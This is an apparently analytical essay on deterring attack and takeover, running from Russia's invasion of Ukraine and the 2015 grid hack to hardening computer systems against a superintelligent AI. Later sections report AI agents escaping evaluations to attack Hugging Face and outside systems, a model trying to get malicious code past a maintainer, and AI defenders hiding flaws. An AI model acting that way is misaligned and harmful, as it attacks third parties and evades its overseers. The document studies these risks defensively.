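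The evidence Moscow could see before the invasion was mixed. Ukraine had fought Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014, but it had lost Crimea that year almost without a fight. In a Ukrainian survey from December 2021, about a third of respondents said they would resist a Russian invasion with weapons, compared with 80% in Finland, although the questions differed. The new Territorial Defence Forces became a separate branch only in January 2022. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units out of their bases shortly before the attack, too late for Moscow to learn much from it.

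Ukraine's government did not publicize its readiness either. Gustafson and colleagues write that Zelensky's administration believed until the last moment that Russia was bluffing or would not dare to invade, and Zelensky had played down the danger in public to avoid panic.

French military intelligence judged the strength of Ukraine's defence more accurately than most. It thought conquering the country would have a "monstrous cost" and therefore doubted that Russia would try. It was right about the cost, but it assumed that Moscow had made the same estimate. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, in which analysts project their own reasoning onto an adversary.

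A defence cannot deter an attacker who does not see it, however well it works afterwards. But Russia's failure to see Ukraine's strength may have made Ukraine easier to defend. Russia sent long columns towards Kyiv because it expected little fighting, and CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* lists poor planning and logistics among the main reasons it failed. If Moscow had recognised the danger, it might not have invaded, but it might also have prepared a better invasion. A state that reveals its defences to deter an attack gives up some of the advantage of facing an unprepared attacker.

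### Would Russia have attacked anyway?

Some scholars put less weight on the misjudgement. Posen, in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), argues that the invasion fits the logic of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects the balance of power to move against it. Roberts, in *'Now or Never'*, similarly argues that Putin considered an immediate war less risky than waiting, and that he feared Ukraine would become a strong NATO bridgehead and try to retake Crimea and the Donbas by force. *Plan Z* (2023), however, tests security motives against other explanations on four points and finds that a mainly defensive motive fits Russia's behaviour poorly on all four.

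In the formula from the first section, fear of the future lowers V, the value to the attacker of leaving things alone. Suppose Moscow expected a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100, when the actual chance was 20%. The other figures are also illustrative, and the punishment is Western sanctions.

| Situation | pB | C | qP | Value of attacking | V | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Moscow expected | 90 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | Yes |
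| An accurate estimate | 20 | 70 | 30 | −80 | 10 | No |
| Accurate, with some fear of waiting | 20 | 70 | 30 | −80 | −40 | No |
| Accurate, with extreme fear of waiting | 20 | 70 | 30 | −80 | −100 | Yes |

The last row is the only one in which Russia would have attacked with an accurate view of the defence. A preventive motive is therefore compatible with Russia's misjudgement, and probably depends on it, because a failed invasion does not prevent anything. After 2022, Ukraine's army grew stronger, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. The ten-day plan also suggests that Putin expected a manageable war, whatever his motive.

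The best evidence that Russia would have invaded even with accurate information is that it kept fighting after it learned what the war would involve. But by then Putin had his own position to protect, and stopping would have meant admitting defeat. Accurate information might well have prevented this invasion, but nobody can show that it would have prevented every later one.

The preventive explanation also shows why building a defence gradually can be dangerous. Western training and weapons made Ukraine harder to conquer each year, which gave Moscow a reason to attack before they took full effect.

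#### Western threats

Bettina Renz, a professor of international security, argues in a US Army War College podcast from November 2023 that the West never had a deliberate strategy for deterring this invasion. NATO concentrated on protecting its own members, and Western governments repeatedly ruled out sending troops to Ukraine. They threatened sanctions but did not threaten to send large quantities of arms until early 2022, which Renz calls too little and too late. SWP's *Failing to Deter Russia's War against Ukraine* (2022) argues that mistaken Western ideas about Russia also weakened the West's attempts at deterrence.

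NATO countries used a promise of arms more effectively after the invasion. According to *Deterrence by delivery of arms*, they committed to keep supplying Ukraine if Russia escalated, so that escalation would not bring success. This is deterrence by denial without a threat to fight. In a foreword to Echevarria (2025), *Weaponizing Risk*, Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College calls NATO's approach successful, though hasty. Its success is hard to verify because Russia may have had other reasons not to escalate further.

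### How Ukraine avoided a takeover

Russia's plan depended on a few early successes, particularly killing or driving out the government. The United States offered to evacuate Zelensky, but he stayed. The Lowy Institute's *Why Putin keeps making same Ukraine mistakes* credits his reported reply, "I need ammunition, not a ride", with uniting Ukrainians, whose resistance then prompted NATO to increase its support. On the second evening he filmed himself with his closest colleagues on a street in central Kyiv, showing officials and soldiers across the country that they still had a government to obey.

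Ukraine protected much of its military by dispersing it. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that Russia struck about 75% of Ukraine's fixed defence sites in the first 48 hours, but Ukraine saved many of its aircraft, air defences and ammunition stocks by moving them. Taiwan's Overall Defense Concept takes much the same approach, and in Ukraine it worked against an attacker that had precise missiles and knew where the bases were.

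Volunteers joined the Territorial Defence Forces, which consisted mostly of part-time soldiers defending their own regions. Ukrainian officials said about 100,000 people had joined by early March. The government handed out thousands of rifles in Kyiv, and residents built roadblocks and took down road signs. In Voznesensk, a southern town with an important bridge, local people blocked the streets and helped soldiers turn back a Russian column.

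People could do much of this without waiting for instructions, so Russia could not have stopped it by capturing one headquarters. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Russian planners overlooked the flexibility of the initial defence and the resilience of command systems, among other things. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, writes in the Atlantic Council's *2022 Review* (2022) that the Russian general staff did not expect such tenacity and skill from the Ukrainians.

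Volunteers did less to stop the Russian advance than heroic accounts suggest. Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about 12 to 1, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues attribute the halt there mainly to concentrated fire from two artillery brigades. Roadblocks and rifles could delay a column but rarely destroyed one. In the south, Russian troops crossed from Crimea over bridges that the Ukrainians had not blown up and captured the city of Kherson in about a week. Residents bravely protested in the streets against armed soldiers, but the city remained occupied until the Ukrainian army freed it in November.

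Foreign help strengthened the regular army more than the volunteers. The warnings from late 2021 gave Western governments time to send anti-tank weapons and train Ukrainian soldiers before the invasion. They continued to provide intelligence afterwards and sent far more weapons than Moscow had expected. Ukraine could not have kept fighting for years on its own stocks. Its resistance in the first week probably convinced governments that their weapons would not fall into Russian hands.

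### The 2015 attack on the power grid

Ukraine had already faced a remote attempt to seize its infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies. Ukraine blamed Russia. The attack was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training company SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

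The hackers first emailed staff Microsoft Office documents that contained malicious software called BlackEnergy 3. When employees opened a document and allowed it to run a small program, the software gave the hackers access to the company's office network. They stole passwords and used them to enter the separate network that controlled the grid. The remote connections between the two networks apparently required only a password.

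They then spent at least six months learning how each company's system worked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the first likely emails to May 2014, 575 days before the power cut. It counts 34 signs of the intrusion during that period that staff had a good chance of noticing.

At about 3:30 in the afternoon, operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. At another company, the hackers sent commands from their own computer. They disconnected at least 27 substations according to SANS and E-ISAC, or more than 50 according to Idaho National Laboratory.

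The malicious software did not cause the power cut directly. The hackers used the ordinary controls in the same way as an operator would. They used destructive software mainly to make recovery harder:

- They replaced the internal software of the devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely.
- They erased essential parts of the hard drives on many of the companies' computers.
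- They scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, which affected a telephone system and data centres.
- They flooded a call centre with thousands of fake calls, so customers could not report the power cut.

SANS and E-ISAC compare the first of these measures to blowing up bridges. The companies responded by disconnecting their control systems and sending engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv, reported a three-hour outage, and all three companies restored power within about six hours.

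#### Why the engineers could still do it by hand

E&E News reported in July 2016 that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. The companies also still employed people who knew where the substations were and which breakers to close. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior American homeland security official, credited "the folks who got in trucks". The areas were fairly small, so the crews could reach the substations in a few hours.

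More than two months later, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely. If they had depended entirely on remote control and repaired it no faster, the outage would have lasted about 60 days instead of six hours. They would surely have hurried the repairs, but people could still have gone weeks without power in winter. Older, manually operable equipment limited what the intruders could achieve, although it did not keep them out.

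SANS and E-ISAC also note that the companies' automation made them attractive targets, because it let someone open breakers at many substations from one place. Michael Assante, a co-author of that report, and two colleagues had argued in 2015 for putting more people and non-programmable controls on the most vital parts of the grid. They recalled a worker called Fred, who slept at his substation and changed the settings when asked.

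There are reasonable objections to bringing Fred back. Marty Edwards, who directed the American government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual operation is harder for a company whose equipment is scattered across several states. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, called returning to manual operation a step backward if it hindered better software security. Manual control also did not remove any malware that might have remained in the system. E&E News quotes Assante asking how engineers would restart a grid if they could no longer trust its devices.

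The US Congress nevertheless took up the idea. *Senate passes King bill protecting energy grid from cyber attacks*, from Senator Angus King's office, says the attack could have been worse without Ukraine's manual technology. The bill funded research into isolating the most important equipment from digital control, which Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* calls a "retro" approach.

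### Repairing the grid during the war

Russia mostly spared the power system in the first months of the invasion, consistent with its plan to use it. After the quick takeover failed, Russia no longer had this reason for restraint, and in October 2022 it began firing missiles and drones at power stations and substations across the country. An attacker has to leave much of a society intact if it wants to run it, but not if it only wants to weaken it.

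Crews cannot undo missile damage to a power grid by closing a breaker. Large transformers weigh hundreds of tons and can take more than a year to replace. Ukrainian crews repaired what they could, often after several strikes on the same site, and moved spare equipment to where it was most needed. Foreign governments and companies sent transformers and generators. Workers built concrete shelters around some of the most important equipment, and grid operators used planned power cuts to share the remaining electricity between districts.

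Connections to other countries also helped. A few hours before the invasion, Ukraine disconnected its grid from those of Russia and Belarus for a planned test, and it never reconnected. On 16 March 2022 it joined the continental European grid, well ahead of schedule, and could later import electricity from its western neighbours.

On 23 November 2022, strikes cut all of Ukraine's working nuclear power stations off from the grid and left most of the country temporarily without power. Engineers reconnected the stations within days, but damage to the power system accumulated. Ukrainian officials said that attacks in the spring of 2024 cut the country's generating capacity by about 9 gigawatts, roughly half of its peak demand the previous winter. In January 2026, further strikes left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating during severe cold.

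Repairs have kept Ukraine functioning at a low level, but they have not persuaded Russia to stop attacking. Although they reduce each missile's effect, Russia can launch more and hope that repair crews eventually run out of transformers.

### Moving the state's records abroad

Ukraine could restore a destroyed database only if it had a copy elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) reports that, before the invasion, Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. This protected the data from foreign interference but left it within range of Russian missiles. Parliament changed the rules about a week before the invasion.

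Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* recounts that company staff met Ukrainian officials on 24 February to discuss which data to save first. Amazon then sent portable storage devices through Poland. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports that each device could store up to 80 terabytes without an internet connection. Officials could therefore copy a database in Kyiv and carry it out of the country.

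By the end of 2022, more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data had moved to Amazon's servers, according to company figures in Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. This included data from 27 ministries and 18 universities. The volume of government data may have been smaller, because in dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud*, the digital ministry gives the same 10 petabytes as the amount of storage available for backups. By June 2022, about 150 state registries or their backups were already abroad or in talks to be transferred, according to GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*.

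Records kept abroad matter most under occupation. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that people in occupied Mariupol whose homes had been destroyed had to move into the homes of residents who had fled. An occupier that gives away a house can't erase a property register stored on a server in another country, so the owners can still prove their claim if they return.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told an Amazon conference that the migration had saved the Ukrainian government and economy. That probably gives it too much credit, since the army also helped save them. But the migration did mean that the state could keep paying pensions and checking identities even if a missile hit a data centre.

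The emergency measure has become permanent. The digital ministry told dev.ua around April 2025 that Diia, the government's app for documents and public services, sent Amazon a copy of its data every day. The government has also adopted rules that let state registers remain abroad after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

Storing copies abroad protects records better against missiles than against hackers. In December 2024 a cyberattack shut down many of the justice ministry's registers, including those for property and marriages, and officials needed several weeks to restore them all. In the meantime, some Ukrainians could not sell a flat or register a marriage in the usual way. Foreign storage also makes the state depend on companies and governments it does not control.

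## Computer systems designed to withstand a superior AI

The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 spent at least six months learning how the power companies' systems worked. A highly capable AI could probably do this much faster, and it might think of attacks that no human defender had anticipated. This complicates hardening, which means making a system harder to break into or take over. Defenders usually imagine what they would do in the attacker's place, but this is unreliable if the attacker is much cleverer than they are.

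In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) look for defences that would work even against a superintelligent AI. They argue that such an AI's abilities would have limits, because it would still have to run on physical machines and would be bound by mathematics and physics like everyone else. They hypothesise that engineers can build useful safeguards on those limits.

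### Limits that apply to any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four concepts from computer security. A primitive is a building block based on mathematics or physics, such as a method of encryption. A protocol sets out how the primitives work together. Practices are the real-world rules that keep a protocol usable. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do.

Suppose a bank accepts payment orders over the internet. The encryption is a primitive, and the procedure the bank and its customer use to exchange keys is a protocol. Locking the keys in a safe every evening is a practice. The threat model might be that the attacker can read all internet traffic but cannot enter the building. If the attacker can bribe the night guard, the bank may lose its money even though the encryption works. A claim that a system is secure therefore means little without a threat model.

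The safeguards would rely on three sorts of limits. The first is computational complexity, the amount of calculation a problem requires. A common type of encryption uses a key of 128 bits (ones and zeros), which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need about ten million years. But an attacker may find a shortcut, and mathematicians have not proved that none exists.

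Information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry, provides another limit. An AI whose files take up a terabyte would need about three months to copy itself out of a data centre over a connection limited to one megabit per second. Greater intelligence would shorten that time only if the AI could make the files smaller or find another connection.

The last limit is physical manipulation. To affect anything outside a computer, an AI needs energy, time, and machines or people to act for it. An air gap uses this limit by keeping a computer disconnected from every network, so an attacker can't reach it with software alone and has to get a person, a device or a signal across the gap.

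Some of these limits are firmer than others. Encryption with a short key depends on an unproven assumption that a certain calculation is hard. An air gap depends on how carefully people maintain it. Information theory can offer a mathematical proof, but only about the information the attacker actually has.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow in stages, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a new defence at each stage. The table lists the four defences in order, with the type of attack each is usually meant to stop.

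| What AIvan can do | What Alice and Bob do | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key stored on a networked computer | Move the key offline | AIvan cannot reach the key through the network |
| Pick up faint signals from their equipment | Put the equipment in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure | The metal blocks radio waves |
| Break ordinary encryption with a quantum computer | Switch to post-quantum algorithms | Nobody knows a fast way to break them, even with a quantum computer |
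| Use new physics to outdo any known computer | Encrypt the message with a one-time pad | AIvan has nothing to calculate the message from |

AIvan might defeat the first three defences by finding, for example, a gap in the shielding or a shortcut through the mathematics, but the one-time pad leaves it no such problem to solve. The pad is a list of random numbers at least as long as the message. Alice and Bob each have a copy, which they destroy after using it once.

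#### Why the pad reveals nothing

Suppose Alice wants to send the word STAY. She numbers the letters of the alphabet from 0 for A to 25 for Z, so STAY becomes 18, 19, 0, 24. The numbers on her pad are 7, 21, 10, 3. She adds each one to the corresponding number in her message and subtracts 26 whenever the total is more than 25. The result is 25, 14, 10, 1, which is ZOKB in letters. Bob subtracts the same pad numbers and gets STAY back.

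AIvan intercepts ZOKB. There are only 26⁴ = 456,976 possible pads of four numbers, and even an old laptop could try them all in a moment. But each pad gives a different answer:

| Pad that AIvan tries | What ZOKB becomes |
|---|---|
| 7, 21, 10, 3 | STAY |
| 13, 0, 15, 23 | MOVE |
| 3, 14, 2, 8 | WAIT |

For every four-letter message there is exactly one pad that turns it into ZOKB. Alice chose her pad at random, so all of these pads are equally likely, and AIvan has no reason to prefer one answer to another. If M is the message and C is the encrypted text, Bayes' rule gives

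P(M | C) = P(C | M) × P(M) / P(C)

The probability of seeing ZOKB is 1/456,976 whatever the message is, so P(C | M) and P(C) are equal and cancel out. This leaves P(M | C) = P(M). If AIvan thought before the interception that STAY was 70% likely, it should still think so afterwards. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published a general proof in 1949 that makes no assumption about the attacker's intelligence or computing power.

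It does assume that the pad is truly random and used only once. If Alice's computer generated the pad with a formula from a short starting number, AIvan could try all the starting numbers. Most of them would produce gibberish for a long message, so the right one would stand out. If she used the same pad for two messages, AIvan could subtract one encrypted text from the other. This would cancel out the pad and leave the difference between the two messages, from which a good codebreaker can often recover text. American codebreakers read parts of Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had reused pages of their pads.

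#### What the pad does not protect

AIvan can still see that Alice has sent a message, and when. It can also try to read the message on Bob's screen, trick Bob into revealing it, or steal the pad. Alice and Bob have to share the pad safely in advance, and a busy organisation would need an enormous supply of random numbers. Most organisations therefore use encryption with short keys.

The example is also narrower than the problem of takeover, because Alice and Bob only need to keep a secret, whereas the operators of a power grid need to stay in control of it. Secrecy helps, since an attacker that cannot learn a password has more trouble issuing commands. But encrypting the operators' messages would not have stopped the Ukrainian hackers, who used the operators' ordinary controls once they were inside. A one-time pad also does not stop an attacker from altering a message. If AIvan knows that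 ZOKB means STAY, it can work out the pad and replace the message with one that Bob will read as MOVE. Engineers need additional methods to check where a command came from and whether anyone has changed it.

### Buying time

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that layered safeguards could force even a superintelligent attacker to spend more time, computing power or energy, and would make its activity more likely to be noticed. They do not claim that Alice and Bob, or anyone else, can be invulnerable, but the defenders could use the extra time to understand the attack and respond. Engineers and AI researchers still have to test this hypothesis.

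This resembles the small states' thinking. The Swiss army could not have stopped Germany at the border but hoped to make the invasion long and difficult. In the formula from the first section, the safeguards raise C, the cost of the attack, and lower p, its chance of success. Detection can lower p further if the defenders respond before the attacker has finished.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the aim but questions the methods. Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards that the RAND report recommends. For example, Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged an Iranian nuclear plant, crossed an air gap. Limiting a connection's bandwidth might not help much, because a short command needs very little. The connection in the earlier example, which takes three months to carry a terabyte,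 can carry a hundred-character instruction in less than a thousandth of a second.

The Stuxnet objection is a good reason not to rely on an air gap alone, but it does not show that air gaps are useless. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that each layer makes the attack harder, and Stuxnet was an exceptionally elaborate operation. The commentary has a stronger case against a bolder claim it quotes from the report, that adding several human guards can reliably reduce AIvan's chance of success to a "vanishingly small" one. That would require the guards to fail independently, which they may not do if the same AI can study and approach all of them.

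Time is another difficulty. The RAND report calls for repeated, thorough security reviews, but the commentary argues that these could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise says that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

The commentary also gives a good reason to try. Most AI safety work aims to make a particular AI safe or to help its developer confine it. Someone careless or malicious can remove these protections from a model whose files are freely available. A hardened power station or bank would be better protected against any AI, whoever built it and whatever its goals.

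### AI attacks on ordinary networks in 2026

Few organisations protect themselves as carefully as Alice and Bob, and recent tests suggest that AI models can already take over networks with much weaker defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

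AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested by May, completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement over the first version was probably real, because the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never completed it. But luck could explain some of the improvement, since each version had only ten attempts.

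Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended network would be. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and told them to attack it. Nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but that the tests cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulations therefore barely test the RAND hypothesis, which depends on defenders noticing the attack and responding.

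The rate of improvement is more worrying than either result. AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long those tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. The exact doubling time is uncertain because there are few very long tasks, and AISI timed human experts on only some of them.

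#### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are AI systems that can carry out a long series of actions without asking for instructions. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

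METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

The isolation failed, and OpenAI did not notice the attack. The opinion piece *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) points out that Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to unknown attackers with abilities comparable to a government's. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack for several days without knowing that the attacker was an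 AI. It could not have retaliated during that time, but it could repair its own systems.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He sees two important differences: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim for complete control. Even so, the incident shows that many agents can work together on an attack nobody asked for, and that a company can fail to notice when its own agents do this.

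#### AISI's own incident

AISI had a similar problem later that month. It was testing seven models on two hacking challenges, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the activity about an hour later.

AISI then examined 122 test runs and found 19 actions against outside systems or people that the tests did not permit. These occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model that Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) links to the actions.

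In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, states that all the attempts failed and that, as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. It was unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with a real person. Axios reports that a second testing organisation found similar incidents and that some attempts across the two sets of tests succeeded.

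Two ordinary defences worked in AISI's case: a careful maintainer and a team that watched network traffic. However, the team took three days to notice the activity, which had started on 25 July, and a skilled attacker might do a lot of damage in that time.

AISI has since tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations that did not expose real people to it. On 28 September it reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off, so the public version may behave differently.

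### Why cheap attacks weaken denial

A network can become cheaper to attack even if nothing about it changes. Suppose a break-in would be worth 100 to an attacker, has a 5% chance of success and costs 20 in skilled human labour. The attacker can expect to lose 15 (5 − 20), so it leaves the network alone. If an AI can do the same work for 1, the attacker can expect to gain 4 (5 − 1). The defence still stops 95% of attacks, but it no longer deters them, and an attacker that fails can try again for another 1.

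Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study of how to detect AI hackers, describe several ways AI could help attackers. Skilled hackers are scarce, so even well-resourced groups have had to choose their targets carefully. AI agents could pursue thousands of targets at once and adapt the attack to each. They could also shorten the months of preparation that a sophisticated attack now requires, leaving defenders less time to respond.

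There is some evidence outside laboratories that AI can save attackers labour. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. AI agents did 80–90% of the work. Humans directed the operation, so it was not a loss of control, but a misaligned AI could presumably save labour in the same way.

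Mittelsteadt and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that can change their approach during an attack. An ordinary computer worm does much the same thing on every machine it infects, so defenders can often stop all its copies with a single update. Agents that respond differently to each network would not share one obvious weakness. They might also find a way around each layer of defence in turn. This would undermine the assumption behind Taiwan's layered coastal defence that an attacker will lose strength at every layer.

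Cheap attacks are most effective against defences that rely on the attacker running out of money or patience. A properly used one-time pad, by contrast, is just as secure after a billion guesses as after one, and an offline machine is harder to attack in bulk because each attack needs some physical way in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's preference for physical and mathematical limits therefore makes more sense as attacks get cheaper.

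Detection can also make up for some of the loss. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that even modest improvements in detection would greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulation, the defenders have the same independent chance of noticing each step, and they stop the attack as soon as they notice one.

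| Chance of noticing each step | Chance that the whole attack goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

The real numbers would be less favourable, because an agent that has learnt to disguise its activity as ordinary network traffic may avoid notice at every step. Agents may also spread an attack over many companies' systems, so that no company sees enough to be suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose combining several kinds of detection, including decoy computers that attract AI intruders, digital identities for legitimate agents, and an international exchange where companies can share warnings.

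### Using AI to repair software

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair flaws in their own systems. They also have some advantages over attackers, because they can examine all their own source code, test changes safely and fix flaws before releasing the software. One repair to widely used software can protect millions of computers once their owners install it.

Developers are starting to see results. In 2025, AI-generated reports of security flaws were often nonsense that wasted reviewers' time, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received many of them. By April 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, curl was getting more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI tools became common.

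AISI has tried the approach on its own systems with several leading models, and every model found flaws worth repairing. AISI concluded that almost any recent language model would be useful to defenders. During the exercise, one basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity.

Defenders might benefit most if they get access to a new model before attackers do. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software were trying to secure that software before similar AI tools became widely available. A head start only helps if they can fix the software in time and users install the fixes.

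Security updates are especially difficult to install on industrial equipment. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, complains that updates have shut down more oil and power sites than Iran, China and Russia combined. Some old machines can't be updated at all, and updating others may require a factory to stop production. The factory may therefore have to wait until its next maintenance period to fix a newly published flaw that attackers can use immediately.

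If the attacker is a misaligned AI, the defender's AI might be misaligned too, particularly if it is another copy of the same model. It could deliberately overlook a flaw, or add a new one while claiming to repair the software. Defenders can reduce this risk by having people or unrelated models check important changes, but checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI for defence.

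Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may well differ between organisations. A large software company with a good security team can probably fix its products faster than before, while a small water company with old equipment may get no such benefit and face more attacks. An AI that needs computing power or influence, and would take them from any source, could concentrate on organisations like the water company.

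### The dispute over denial in cyberspace

Long before AI agents could attack a network, strategists were arguing about whether computer defences can deter anyone. *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) describes denial as the oldest and most basic form of cyber deterrence. Defenders reduce the number of ways into a network and make it harder to move around inside, hoping that attackers will run out of time and patience.

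Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zürich, doubts that this has much effect on attackers' decisions. Attackers weigh costs and benefits differently, if at all, and a very secure computer may attract the most skilled and persistent ones. He also finds no correlation in the available data between spending on security and the number or probability of breaches. But organisations that expect more attacks have more reason to spend on defence, so frequent attacks could hide a real benefit from that spending.

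He thinks denial works best for a country like North Korea, which has few computers and little connection to the outside world. Highly digital countries such as the United States have too many changing systems to protect. If he is right, deterrence by denial is hardest for the countries where an AI has the most to seize.

Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman argued in 2016 that defence alone can at best achieve a draw in cyberspace, because attackers will keep trying and will find new ways in. Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller concluded a year later that the United States should constantly engage its adversaries in their own networks, a strategy called persistent engagement. US Cyber Command essentially adopted it in 2018.

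Others tried to rescue denial by making it more aggressive. In 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a government advisory body, proposed "layered cyber deterrence", which combined deterrence with operations against adversaries. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2021 that denial should include attacks on an adversary's hacking tools and infrastructure. Such attacks are a form of what Zilincik and Sweijs call capability elimination.

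Soesanto is not convinced that such operations deter anyone either. American operations disrupted Trickbot, a criminal hacking network, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda, but both recovered. An escaped AI with copies in several countries might also recover.

Martin Libicki thinks the prospects for cyber denial are dim. He doubts that defences discourage attackers from trying, but he does not consider them pointless. Soesanto similarly argues that a network that absorbs an attack and recovers has not deterred that attack, although its resilience may discourage the same attacker from coming back.

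The critics make a strong case that good security can't be expected to deter attackers. But their evidence is mostly about whether attackers try, so it provides a much weaker case against good security itself.

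## Power, factories, robots and the people who run them

An AI that could break into any computer would still need electricity, and most power stations would soon stop without people to run them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University starts from this dependence on physical things. He asks what people could cut off if an AI escaped their control, and how they could prepare to survive doing so.

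### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five survival dependencies, the things an AI needs to keep operating. It needs all five to operate worldwide, but some of them might be enough to keep it going in one region. The table follows his order, roughly from least to most harmful to shut down.

| Dependency | Who runs it now | What people do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and some AI developers | Replace failed parts and maintain the cooling |
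| Networks | Telephone and internet companies, owners of undersea cables | Repair cables and exchanges |
| Robots | The factories, warehouses and other firms that own them | Maintain, move and reprogram them |
| Production | Chip makers such as TSMC and their many suppliers | Operate and repair very specialised machines |
| Power | Electricity companies, grid operators and fuel suppliers | Deliver fuel, balance the grid and mend lines |

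Private companies own much of this equipment. A government that wanted to shut it down would need the legal power to give those companies orders, as Finland's government has in an emergency.

### Three classes of response

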